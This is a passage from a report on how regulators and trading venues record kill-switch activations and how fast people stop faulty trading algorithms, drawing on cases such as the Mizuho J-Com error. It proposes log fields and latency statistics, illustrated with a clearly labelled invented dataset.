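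A customer who wants BrokerTec to cancel an order phones its support desk and sends an e-mail giving the trader's ID, the order's ID, whether the order is to buy or sell, the amount, the price and the firm's identifier. The desk checks that the request is authorised and that the order has not traded. After a supervisor checks the action, the desk cancels the order, records what it did and e-mails a confirmation.

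This works well enough for one mistaken order, but a firm whose algorithm had left 10,000 orders in the book would struggle to list them all. The policy does not specify whether a shorter request would be accepted, and it sets no time limit for any step.

BrokerTec can act without a request when its monitoring finds duplicate or erroneous orders, although its staff first confirm the error with the customer. A clearing house can ask BrokerTec to cancel the orders of a member that has defaulted, and BrokerTec contacts the member only after cancelling them. A regulator can tell BrokerTec to suspend a customer. Requests from clearing houses and regulators normally go through the head of compliance.

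Afterwards BrokerTec may ask the customer which technical failures disabled its own kill switch. If the customer trades by algorithm, BrokerTec records the event and includes it in its annual risk assessment of that customer. Of the published rules and policies described so far, this comes closest to a routine record of activations, but it would be a poor sample of stops. BrokerTec requires customers who trade by algorithm to have their own kill switch, so a request from one of them probably means that the switch failed. Stops that customers made without BrokerTec's help would not appear in the record.

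The times would also be incomplete. The request and the confirmation would show roughly how long BrokerTec took, including the supervisor's check, but not how long the customer spent noticing the fault and trying its own controls before calling, unless the customer chose to disclose this later.

### Exchange kill switches in the United States

After the SEC's October 2012 roundtable, US exchanges developed kill switches that depend less on phone calls. Nasdaq's is optional. A member sets a maximum value for its executed trades, and the exchange's software warns the member as it approaches that limit. If the member exceeds the limit, the software disables its connections and cancels its open orders.

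The New York Stock Exchange later adopted controls that a member, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, can set. These firms choose whether, when the member breaks a limit, the exchange only sends a notice, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels resting ones. Either firm can also instruct the exchange to do both whether or not the member has reached a limit.

An exchange's log could use "kill switch" for both automatic responses to a preset limit and decisions made by people, and only the decisions would show how fast people act.

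Each exchange also sees only the trades on its own market. If a firm sets a limit of $100 million on each of ten exchanges and a faulty router spreads its orders evenly across them, the first kill switch triggers only when the firm has traded about $1 billion in total.

### What the venue's order records mark

RTS 24, another set of detailed EU rules, governs the records that venues keep of every order for regulators to inspect. High-frequency firms use codes from RTS 24 in their own order records. Venues' records distinguish cancellations by a member (CAME) from cancellations by the venue (CAMO), so a regulator could count how often venues cancelled members' orders.

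It could not show how many of those were emergencies, because CAMO also covers an automatic protection that withdraws a market maker's quotes, which can happen often on a busy day. REMH, the code for intervention by the venue's staff, probably applies when a BrokerTec customer's switch has failed, but it also covers other interventions. No code identifies a clearing house or a regulator as the source of a request.

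RTS 24 has a code for an order that the venue rejects, but apparently none for a rejected cancellation. If a firm tried to cancel an order and failed, the order's history might therefore show only that it continued to trade.

### A cancellation that failed in Tokyo

On 8 December 2005, long before RTS 24, an employee of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company, for ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. J-Com was making its stock market debut in Tokyo that morning and had only 14,500 shares in issue.

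The Tokyo Stock Exchange's own automated system kept matching Mizuho's order with buyers, and people could not stop it. No algorithm had gone wrong at Mizuho, but the case is still useful because the lawsuit that followed established many of the times to the second. SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), slides from a Japanese seminar on software law, sets out the sequence of events that the Tokyo High Court found.

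| Time | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | Mizuho's employee dismisses a price warning and sends the order | t0, and t1 on the earliest reading |
| About 9:28 | A colleague sees that the order is a mistake; exchange staff also notice it | t2 |
| 9:29:21 | The colleague enters a cancellation | t3 |
| 9:29:26 | The exchange's system replies that the order has fully traded | |
| 9:31:29 | Sales pass the number of J-Com shares in issue | |
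| 9:33:25 | Sales pass three times that number | |
| About 9:36 | Mizuho tells the exchange that it cannot cancel | |
| 9:37:17 | The order disappears from the book | t4 |

Mizuho gave the stop command 85 seconds after sending the order, but the order stayed in the market for another 7 minutes and 56 seconds, so about 85 percent of the delay came after the decision to stop. In Citigroup's case, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the mistake.

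The reply at 9:29:26 was wrong and inconsistent, since it also gave the number of shares sold as 1,822. The exchange's system had converted the ¥1 price to the lowest price allowed that day. The system needed a marker to find such an order again, but the first round of matching erased it, so the cancellation program found nothing left to cancel. Fujitsu, which built the system, had introduced this fault in 2000 while fixing another cancellation problem.

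Repeated cancellations also failed as long as buyers kept trading with the order, according to 十亀 (2013), *みずほ証券対東証控訴審 情報システム・ソフトウェア障害について*. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported four attempts, all rejected, though the published chronologies of the court case give a time for only the first. The Tokyo Stock Exchange initially blamed Mizuho for entering the wrong price in its cancellation, but withdrew that explanation and apologised four days after the incident in *To All Investors And Concerned Parties*.

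Mizuho finally removed the order by buying the shares itself. The purchase was delayed because Mizuho's trading system blocked it for exceeding a size limit meant to prevent mistakes. Staff then switched to an exchange-supplied terminal, which had no such limit. *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任* (千手, 2013), a note on the earlier District Court judgment, puts the start of the buying at 9:35:33, ten seconds earlier than the High Court slides do. Mizuho ended up buying 467,688 of the 610,000 shares it had offered.

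### The halt that came too late

The exchange could also have stopped the order by halting trading in J-Com. Its staff noticed the order at about 9:28 and phoned Mizuho at 9:29:46, but gave the wrong stock code. They called again with the right one at 9:30:39. At 9:32:39 a Mizuho employee told them that, as far as he or she knew, someone was dealing with it.

Meanwhile, staff at the exchange disagreed about whether to halt trading. One thought they might have no choice, while others were reluctant to stop other investors from trading. A halt of this kind needed an executive's approval, and the head of the responsible group was in a meeting when the order arrived. He decided to halt trading at about 9:37:25, roughly eight seconds after the order had gone.

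The High Court ruled in July 2013 that the exchange could have halted trading by 9:35:00. It did not expect a halt at 9:28, because the exchange could reasonably assume that Mizuho would cancel its order. But soon after 9:33:30, when sales already exceeded three times the shares in issue, staff could have recognised without much difficulty that something was badly wrong. The court allowed about a minute after that to carry out the decision.

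This is a rare case of a court setting a time by which people should have stopped an automated system. The deadline fell about seven minutes after the exchange first saw the order, but only about a minute and a half after the court thought the problem had become obvious.

The District Court's cut-off of 9:35:00 is open to dispute. 東城 (2010), presenting the judgment to an earlier SOFTIC seminar in *ジェイコム株誤発注事件*, pointed out that the group responsible for halts had known of the order for only three and a half minutes when sales passed the threshold. Its staff were also still trying to check the facts with Mizuho at 9:35:25. Some participants suspected that the court had chosen the cut-off to divide the loss fairly. If so, it may reflect what the judges considered a fair settlement more than how fast exchange staff can react.

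The exchange's rules made it liable only for intent or gross negligence. According to 弥永 (2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, the High Court did not consider the software fault gross negligence, because the developers could not easily have avoided or found it. But it did find the late halt grossly negligent. For the damages, it counted only trades from 9:35 onwards, on which Mizuho lost about ¥15 billion, or some ¥110 million for every second until the order disappeared. It then cut the damages by 30 percent for Mizuho's own carelessness.

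With legal costs, the award came to about ¥10.7 billion, the same as in the 2009 judgment, according to The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013). Mizuho had claimed about ¥41.5 billion.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange later gave a new manager the authority to halt trading, planned a dedicated emergency line to its members and began work on software to reject clearly erroneous orders. Under RTS 7, an EU or UK venue must also be able to cancel completed trades when its trading system malfunctions, so a venue there might reverse the trades if a similar fault happened today.

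### Counts of pauses in US shares

US exchanges publish detailed counts of stops under Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), rules that prevent shares from trading too far from their recent price. SEC staff describe LULD as a more finely calibrated successor to the single-stock circuit breakers in force during Knight's failure. The exchanges began phasing it in on 8 April 2013.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) mechanism. During regular trading hours, software sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is usually 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for smaller ones. With a 5 percent band, a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

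A share enters a "limit state" if the highest bid reaches the top of the price band or the lowest asking price reaches the bottom. If the orders at that price have not traded or been withdrawn within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% |

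Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses averaged about 43 per trading day in 2025. The exchanges and FINRA must give the SEC annual and quarterly reports and make them public, according to the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page. LULD pauses are a natural starting point for an analyst who wants thousands of recorded stops.

The rules set each pause at five minutes, so averaging the durations of pauses would only reproduce that figure. The 15-second limit states look more promising, because nearly nine in ten end without a pause. Some may end because a trader noticed a mistake and withdrew an order, while others end because someone else traded with the order or an algorithm cancelled it. The annual report does not separate these cases, and the committee regards the number of events as more relevant than the time that shares spend in them.

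The number of pauses is also a poor measure of how many algorithms went wrong. Prices can move 10 percent in five minutes on real news, especially in small companies. About 65 percent of the 2025 pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The 22 percent rise in pauses from 2024 could reflect a more volatile year, without any change in how firms control their software.

The counts probably miss the fastest stops, as do the disruption notices that futures exchanges send to the CFTC. A pause also applies to only one stock, so pausing one of the 154 stocks that Knight's router was trading would not have stopped it from trading the other 153.

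The counts may soon cover more of the day because US exchanges plan to begin overnight trading in December 2026, and the committee is preparing price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time.

### Five seconds in May 2010

A five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is often cited as a successful automatic stop. US share prices fell sharply within minutes that afternoon. At 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, part of CME Group, paused trading in the exchange's main S&P 500 futures contract after detecting that further trades would trigger a cascade of stop orders and push the price down too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.

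An investment firm had been using an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, without regard to price or time. In their joint report later that year, SEC and CFTC staff found that the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., more than five minutes after the exchange's pause.

The five seconds were therefore a setting in the exchange's software. No one at the exchange had to recognise a problem first, and no one at the selling firm gave a stop command. If the algorithm's instructions were what the firm wanted, there was no fault to correct and no override latency to measure.

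CME still uses automatic pauses. A tutorial on the website of Interactive Brokers, a US broker, describes several in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the US announced it would suspend new tariffs. Traders were reacting to news that day, but a data set that recorded only the pauses would look much the same if a broken algorithm had caused them.

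## What supervisors have collected from firms

US exchanges can publish counts of trading pauses because their own software makes the pauses. A count of how often firms stop their own algorithms would have to come from the firms, and their regulators seem the most likely to have collected one. EU and UK regulators can demand such records, and since 2024 they have looked closely at firms' controls. Judging by what they published, they mostly gathered descriptions of the controls. Neither ESMA nor the FCA published a figure for how often the controls triggered.

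### ESMA's joint exercise in 2024

On 11 January 2024, ESMA (2024) launched a common supervisory action on pre-trade controls, a joint exercise in which national regulators across the EU examine these controls at the firms they supervise. ESMA and the national regulators had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms after the flash crash of May 2022, which Citigroup's mistaken order set off. Some commentaries confuse the two and date the joint exercise to 2022.

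The 2024 exercise went into more detail on how firms set their controls and used hard and soft blocks, how the controls worked with credit and risk limits, who monitored them, and what happened when a firm outsourced trading to a country outside the EU, but not on kill functionality.

Finland's regulator, FIN-FSA, described its part in the exercise in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt, 2024). FIN-FSA e-mailed questions, based on ESMA's templates, to the Finnish firms that had notified it of their algorithmic trading, and then asked each firm for further details. It did not include foreign firms that trade on the Helsinki exchange, because their home regulators supervise them.

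This method shows a regulator what controls firms say they have. Manninen and colleagues found it difficult to judge from the answers whether the firms had set up their controls appropriately. The firms were also too few, and their trading too varied, to support general conclusions about good practice.

Some of the answers show how hard it would be to count triggers consistently. For part of their trading, two firms used a risk service that a trading venue offers its members. The venue's software blocks the order, so the original record is presumably the venue's, and a firm that counted only its own triggers would miss that block.

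Another firm's algorithms automatically slow down once they reach a set number of messages. A slowed algorithm is still trading, so a faulty one is still doing damage. If the firm logs the slowdown as a trigger, someone reading the log later could mistake it for a stop.

One firm tested its warnings whenever it introduced or changed an algorithm, but it had not verified its controls' settings since introducing them. A low trigger count at such a firm could result from careful trading or from limits as loose as Merrill Lynch's.

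FIN-FSA's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025), a short summary of the regulator's findings, drew attention to firms whose risk and compliance staff had little part in monitoring the controls. At some firms compliance staff had no role, and at one firm neither compliance nor risk management did, so operational staff dealt with the alerts alone. At that firm, any record of the response to an alert would come from the side of the business that had caused it.

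### What ESMA expects firms to count

In its July 2025 summary of the exercise's results, ESMA concluded that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It did not say how many firms had built in these controls. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reprints the summary.

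The supervisory briefing followed on 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) intended this non-binding guidance to help national regulators supervise in similar ways.

ESMA's definition of a hard block may be stricter than the one many firms had used. Under it, a trader cannot lift the block, even with another person's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. ESMA wants firms to write hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible.

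A soft block should trigger at a lower threshold than the hard one. ESMA wants both the trader and monitoring staff to see the warning, and several soft blocks together should prompt the staff to check for unusual trading. The 646 warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed would presumably have been enough to prompt a check, although an alert only helps if someone is watching the screen.

The Finnish firms all told FIN-FSA that a trader could not lift a hard block without someone else at the firm taking part. This might not satisfy ESMA's definition if the other person simply agreed and nobody reviewed the limit. A firm in that position would have to change how its blocks work or reclassify some of them as soft, so its counts of hard blocks from before and after the change would not be comparable.

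ESMA expects firms to collect statistics on their pre-trade controls, including at least how many times the controls triggered over a set period. It expects firms to use these figures to judge whether the controls work and to revise their settings. It also wants performance indicators that reveal risky practices and show whether limits are suitable, but it lets firms choose the indicators and the length of the period.

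A firm that collected only this minimum could contribute very little to a benchmark. Suppose Firm A's price limits triggered 300 times in a quarter in which it sent 3 million orders, while Firm B's triggered 60 times in 60,000 orders. Firm B had a fifth as many triggers, but it blocked one order in 1,000, ten times Firm A's rate of one in 10,000. ESMA's minimum includes the trigger counts but not the order totals needed to calculate these rates. It also omits times, so neither firm could work out how quickly anyone had responded to a trigger.

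Dividing triggers by the number of algorithms or strategies would not make firms comparable either. ESMA noted that some firms group several instruments and venues into a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands of strategies. A firm could lower its triggers per strategy just by splitting the same trading into more strategies.

ESMA also does not expect firms to count uses of the kill switch, so a firm could follow all of the briefing's guidance on statistics without recording how often staff used the switch.

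ESMA did not ask firms to send the counts to anyone, but it encouraged national regulators to use the guidance in thematic reviews and on-site inspections, so an inspector could reasonably ask to see them. If another company runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the provider's consent and to give it access to the records, so the firm should still be able to answer an inspector's questions.

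There is a reasonable case for leaving the counts with the firms. Raw totals depend heavily on how tightly a firm sets its limits, so a regulator that compared firms by their totals would give them a reason to loosen those limits. Regulators also might not use the counts they received. Citigroup's own managers failed to monitor how often traders dismissed soft blocks.

On the other hand, a regulator that receives neither the counts nor the settings may not discover a limit like Merrill's until it has failed to stop a bad order. Collecting both would solve much of the problem of comparing firms, but firms would have a longer return to fill in.

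### The FCA's review of ten firms

For its August 2025 review, the FCA chose a mix of ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It first examined each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had covered every part of RTS 6 and whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. It then sent a data request and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

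All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most tailored them to the type of algorithm and asset. The weaknesses mainly concerned responsibility for the algorithms and controls. Some firms had not documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms' lists of algorithms also left out the people approved to operate each one. After an incident at such a firm, it might be impossible to establish who should have stopped the algorithm earlier, even if the time it stopped is known.

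The FCA's most relevant findings on timing concern alerts about possible market abuse. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to investigate and close these alerts, and at some firms a few staff were responsible for a great many of them. The FCA gave no durations, and any it gave would have measured how long staff took to investigate suspicious trading, which may already have ended, rather than how long they took to stop a running algorithm.

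The published review gives no trigger counts and does not mention the kill switch. But the FCA presented it as a set of high-level observations and may have collected more than it published, so someone asked for the FCA's data request under the UK's freedom of information law. The FCA released the request as Annex A to its reply, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The reply does not describe the questions, so only the annex can show whether the FCA asked the ten firms how often their controls had triggered.

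The FCA also disclosed that it had obtained attestations from two firms, formally confirming that they had made or would make required improvements. It had made no additional data requests since completing the review, although it had said it would continue to assess firms' controls. The reply dates from September 2025, only weeks after the review came out, so it is weak evidence about what the FCA did later. A regular return that firms already filed might not count as an additional request either. But the FCA did not mention one in its review, where a regular count of activations would have been clearly useful if it had held one.

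### Dutch self-assessments

The Netherlands' financial markets regulator, the AFM, has collected self-assessments from firms for longer. It analysed those of twenty proprietary trading firms in 2019, according to *Algorithmic trading*, a page for firms on its website. It also offers firms an optional template. In the version it suggested at the time, a firm rates its compliance with each article of RTS 6 as good, pass, insufficient or not applicable.

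The kill functionality has its own row in this template. A firm that used its switch 40 times in a year and a firm that never used it could both correctly enter "good". The grade records the firm's opinion of its kill switch, which helps a supervisor decide which firms to visit but can't be used to calculate a rate of use or a response time.

The AFM went further in its 2020 project and published the results in *Algorithmic trading* (2021). After reading parts of the self-assessments, it examined a small number of firms and venues more closely, reviewing their documents and holding an average of five interviews. It grouped its findings on the firms under nine articles of RTS 6, none of them Article 12, which covers the kill functionality.

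The AFM found that compliance staff at most proprietary trading firms either had direct access to the kill switch or were in contact with someone who did. It added that merely having a kill switch was not enough to meet the rule on the role of compliance staff.

The AFM's introduction also lists a failure of emergency controls such as the kill functionality among "real-life examples" of controls that did not work, but names no case there. The AFM had evidently heard of at least one such failure, so supervisors may know more about activations than they publish. Knowing of a few notable cases does not mean they have a log of every activation.

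The AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published on 1 April, announced another collection, in which the regulator would ask some investment firms and banks for their validation reports in the third quarter of the year. The AFM intended to follow the themes of ESMA's briefing, which might lead some firms to include their trigger counts, but the announcement did not specifically ask for them.

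At the same time, the AFM reduced what firms must tell it. They now need to notify it only when they start or stop trading algorithmically on a Dutch venue or offering clients direct electronic access. They can also leave two articles of RTS 6 out of their annual self-assessment, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage IT risks, now covers the same subjects.

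One of the two is Article 14, under which a firm sets its policy for using the kill switch. The self-assessment would still cover whether the switch meets Article 12. But the AFM might no longer learn from it when the firm intends to use the switch, and activation counts from different firms are hard to interpret without that policy. The firm must still have the policy, so the AFM could ask for it separately.

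### Incident reports

Regulators also receive reports from firms after some incidents, and these may include times. RTS 6 requires only one kind of incident report, on security. Security is covered by Article 18, the other article that Dutch firms can leave out of their self-assessments. In 2021 the AFM expected firms to notify it "promptly" of security incidents but did not set a number of hours. DORA and the UK's planned incident reporting rules extend beyond algorithmic trading.

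The value of any such report for a benchmark depends on which moments it records. If a form has a field for when the firm detected the incident, one firm might enter the time of the first automatic alert (t1) and another the time a person understood the problem (t2). At Citigroup those moments were more than ten minutes apart. A field for the end of the incident could likewise refer to the last faulty order (t4) or to the firm's return to normal business. Knight's router stopped after about 45 minutes, but the firm was still looking for money to cover its losses days later.

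Neither field would record the time of the stop command (t3). Without it, an analyst could not tell a firm that took ten minutes to decide from one that decided at once and then had trouble cancelling, as Mizuho did in Tokyo. A useful form would need separate fields for the times of the first alert, the decision to stop and the last cancellation, and would need to show whether a person or software made the decision.

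Rules on IT incidents might also exclude some of the most informative cases. Knight's failure would easily count as a software fault, but Citigroup's algorithm sold shares as instructed, so a firm might reasonably regard a similar event as a trading error instead of an IT incident. Incident reports, like the disruption notices that US futures exchanges send to the CFTC, would probably omit the quickest stops.

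The Dutch regulator's early work on DORA at trading venues has resembled its reviews of self-assessments more than a study of incidents. In June 2025 the AFM asked four venues to show that they complied with a set of DORA's detailed rules on managing IT risk. To limit the burden on them, it examined only the design of their controls, such as policies and procedures. Such a review can show that a venue has an emergency procedure, but not how long its staff took when they last followed it.

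In the UK, the main new source of incident reports did not yet exist in early 2026. According to the *UK Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a January timetable of planned financial regulation, the regulators still had to publish their final rules on reporting incidents and on outsourcing and other third-party arrangements. Firms would then have 12 months before the rules took effect, so the first reports under the new rules could not arrive before 2027. Collecting enough reports about trading algorithms to compare would probably take several years.

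### Who holds which record

The table lists the main records described so far. "On request" means a regulator can demand the record but does not routinely receive it.

| Record | Who holds it | How a regulator obtains it | Main gap for timing a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger counts for pre-trade controls, as ESMA expects | The firm | On request or at an inspection | The minimum is a total, without times |
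| Log of kill-switch use | The firm, if it keeps one | On request | RTS 6 does not set its contents |
| Annual validation report under RTS 6 | The firm | On request | Need not list activations |
| High-frequency firm's order records | The firm, for five years | On request | Same code for emergency and routine cancellations |
| Trading venue's order records | The venue | On request | Same code for emergency and routine cancellations |
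| Request to BrokerTec to cancel a customer's orders | BrokerTec | Presumably on request | Omits the customer's delay before calling |
| US broker's reasons for raising a limit that triggered | The broker | On request | Covers bypasses, not stops |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | A central US database | Direct access | No reason for a cancellation |
| Limit Up-Limit Down pauses | US exchanges | Regular public reports | The length of a pause is fixed in advance |
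| Notices of disruption on US futures exchanges | The CFTC | Exchanges must notify it | Misses stops quick enough to prevent disruption |
| Security incident report under RTS 6 | The national regulator | Firms must report material breaches | Omits ordinary software faults |
| Evidence from enforcement cases | The regulator, which publishes part of it | By investigation | Covers a few serious failures, often without t2 or t3 |

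## Turning activation records into a measure of override latency

Regulators did not design these records to time a stop, but a firm could time its own stops if it recorded a few timestamps for each event and knew how much its algorithms had traded. Regulators in two other fields have collected similar data. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how long a safety driver took to assume control after the car raised an alert. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated an average of 0.83 seconds from the first reports. US nuclear power plants report their unplanned emergency shutdowns. Both schemes had problems that a register of trading stops would also have.

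### Splitting the delay

The moments t0 to t4 give three intervals that add up to a total. The last column uses the invented broker whose counter failed.

| Measure | Formula | Invented broker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | t1 − t0 | 4 seconds |
| Decision time | t3 − t1 | 126 seconds |
| Time to take effect | t4 − t3 | 3 seconds |
| Total | t4 − t0 | 133 seconds |

Decision time includes the time someone takes to notice the signal. If the firm knows t2, the moment of recognition, it can split decision time there, but often it will not know. t3 should be the time of the first stop command, even if that command fails, so that failed cancellations like Mizuho's lengthen the time to take effect.

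The formulas give misleading results when a signal comes before the fault. If the broker's 09:40 log entry counts as the first signal, the detection time becomes minus 20 minutes, and most of the decision time falls before there was anything to stop.

A simple fix is to start the decision time at t0 or t1, whichever is later, and to set the detection time to zero if the signal came first. The firm then records the gap between the signal and t0 separately as a warning time. The broker would have a warning time of 20 minutes and a decision time of 130 seconds. Knight would have a warning time of about 89 minutes, counted from the first e-mail, and its 45 minutes of faulty trading would not change.

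Firms would also disagree about which signals count. A firm that counts only formal alerts will usually have longer detection times and shorter decision times than one that counts every line in a log file. The total doesn't depend on this choice, so a decision time means little unless the firm publishes the total with it.

### Stops per algorithm-day

The frequency of stops also needs a formula:

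frequency = activations during real events ÷ exposure

Exposure measures how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Two possible units are algorithm-days (one algorithm running for one trading day) and millions of orders. Algorithm-days seem better for kill switches, since people usually stop a whole algorithm, and orders seem better for pre-trade blocks, which stop one order at a time. Because firms define an algorithm so differently, collecting both would be safer.

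The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a rate of this kind for reactors. *RIS 00-021* (2000) gives the formula for a version the NRC tried out that year. The formula divides a reactor's unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters by its hours of operation in that period, then multiplies the result by 7,000, about the number of hours a reactor runs in a year at 80 percent availability. A reactor with one shutdown in 8,000 hours scores 0.875. One shutdown in 1,000 hours would give a score of 7, which looks alarming for one event, so the NRC shows no score for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 hours. The plant must still report the data.

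The NRC leaves out shutdowns planned as part of a test. Trading firms would need the same rule, because they test their kill switches and a careful firm may test more often than required. They would also need to count human and automatic triggers separately.

One algorithm that fails five times is a different problem from five algorithms that each fail once. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) handles a similar issue in the California data by treating takeovers as events that can recur in the same car and using each car's mileage as its exposure. A trading log could be analyzed the same way if each entry identified the algorithm.

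### What a log entry needs

A draft of California's reporting rule for self-driving cars covered most of what a trading log would need (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2016). It asked for the time between the alert and the driver taking control, the miles each car drove itself every month, and whether the takeover was part of a planned test.

The California DMV then dropped two of these items from the rule. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records the removal of the planned-test question, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found reaction times only in the reports for 2015 to 2017. In 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* still required companies to report who or what had started each takeover, but not how long it took.

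Even while the rule required reaction times, only two of the seven companies in the first reports, Google and Mercedes-Benz, gave exact ones. Others wrote upper limits such as "< 1 sec", which Dixit and colleagues could not use. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) also found the reports cumbersome to process and had to convert them by hand for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*. A trading log should therefore record clock times in fixed fields, and the analyst should calculate the latency from them.

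| Field | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Firm, algorithm and software version | To link repeated faults |
| Test, real fault or false alarm | To keep drills and precautionary stops apart from faults |
| t0, with the first faulty order's identifier | To start the total, and to check it against the venue's records |
| t1, and which signal it was | To separate detection from decision |
| t2, if anyone recorded it, and how | To separate noticing from deciding |
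| t3, and whether a person or software gave the command | To keep human and automatic stops apart |
| What the command did | To tell cancelled orders from a disabled algorithm |
| t4, and how the fault ended | To find faults that nobody stopped |
| The limits in force at the time | To interpret a change in the number of triggers |

The firm would also need to record its algorithm-days and orders every month, including months without events. It should open an entry for every fault it finds, even one that ended before anyone tried to use the kill switch. Otherwise the log will leave out some of the slowest responses.

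Keeping these records looks inexpensive for a firm that already monitors its algorithms. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for what happens after a throttle triggers or blocks trigger repeatedly, and filling in a log entry could be one more step in those procedures. The fields t0 and t2 are hard to fill in because someone has to work them out afterwards. The California DMV (2026) told autonomous vehicle manufacturers to start filing monthly reports on standard templates from 26 August 2026. These new rules suggest that a regulator can also impose a fixed format, though the reports no longer cover every takeover.

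### A year of invented faults

The data in this example are invented. A broker runs 40 algorithms on each of 250 trading days, or 10,000 algorithm-days, and sends 50 million orders. Its log for the year has 16 entries. Five are tests and 11 are real faults, which are listed below in order of decision time. All times are in seconds, and a plus sign means the fault ended before any person gave a stop command.

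| Fault | What ended it | Detection | Decision | Taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trader | 3 | 35 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | Throttle | 5 | 45+ | 1 | 51 |
| 3 | Trader | 4 | 50 | 1 | 55 |
| 4 | Risk manager | 10 | 80 | 3 | 93 |
| 5 | Trader | 5 | 120 | 2 | 127 |
| 6 | The order expired | 20 | 150+ | None | 170 |
| 7 | Risk manager | 60 | 200 | 4 | 264 |
| 8 | Throttle | 5 | 240+ | 1 | 246 |
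| 9 | Trader | 15 | 420 | 30 | 465 |
| 10 | The market closed | 30 | 600+ | None | 630 |
| 11 | Risk manager | 300 | 900 | 20 | 1,220 |

People stopped seven faults, or 0.7 per 1,000 algorithm-days, and the throttle stopped two more, or 0.2 per 1,000. If the broker counted every event logged as an activation, including the five tests, it would report 1.4 per 1,000, twice the rate of human stops.

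The median decision time for the seven human stops is 120 seconds. This is too low because it leaves out four faults that ended after staff had a signal but before they acted. In fault 10, staff had a signal for ten minutes without acting, so the broker knows only that a person would have taken longer than 600 seconds. Statisticians call such observations censored. Slow responses are the most likely to be censored because they give a fault more time to end in some other way.

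Counting the four as if someone had stopped them when they ended raises the median of all 11 to 150 seconds. That is still too low, because each of the four would have taken longer to stop. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, takes the human stops in order, calculates the share of the faults still running that continued past each one, and multiplies these shares together. A censored fault counts as still running until it ends, and then drops out.

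| Human stop at | Faults still running just before | Estimated share not yet stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 11 | 91% |
| 50 seconds | 9 | 81% |
| 80 seconds | 8 | 71% |
| 120 seconds | 7 | 61% |
| 200 seconds | 5 | 48% |

With the censored faults included, the median is 200 seconds, the point at which the estimated share falls below half. This is two-thirds longer than the first figure. The method assumes that faults that ended by themselves were otherwise like those that continued. This may be false, because a trader who sees that an order is about to expire might reasonably leave it alone. Without this assumption, the median must lie between 150 seconds (if people would have stopped all four censored faults just after they ended) and 420 seconds (if nobody would ever have stopped them).

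The median total time is 170 seconds, which needs no correction because every fault ended. A regulator can use this figure to see how long faulty orders were in the market, but it combines faults ended by people with those ended by throttles or the market close.

Seven stops is also a very small sample. If they were a random sample of the broker's stops, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all seven fell on the same side of the true median, so the broker could be about 98 percent confident that the median lies between its fastest and slowest stops, 35 seconds and 15 minutes. Most firms would need many years of records, or other firms' data, to estimate their median much more precisely.

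### A firm with no activations

Another firm might report no activations in 1,000 algorithm-days. If the chance of an activation on any one algorithm-day is p, the chance of none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so that is the 95 percent upper limit on the firm's activation rate per algorithm-day. With no activations, the limit is about three divided by the number of algorithm-days.

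A limit of 0.3 percent allows up to three activations per 1,000 algorithm-days, more than four times the invented broker's human rate. A firm with the broker's rate would have about an even chance of recording none in 1,000 algorithm-days. A firm would need about 4,300 algorithm-days without an activation to show, with the same confidence, that its rate was lower than the broker's.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that algorithm-days are independent. One bad software release can break 40 algorithms on the same morning, so 1,000 algorithm-days from 40 algorithms that share code carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would. A firm with no activations has no decision times and can report only times from drills, which belong in a separate column.

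### Few stops, for good or bad reasons

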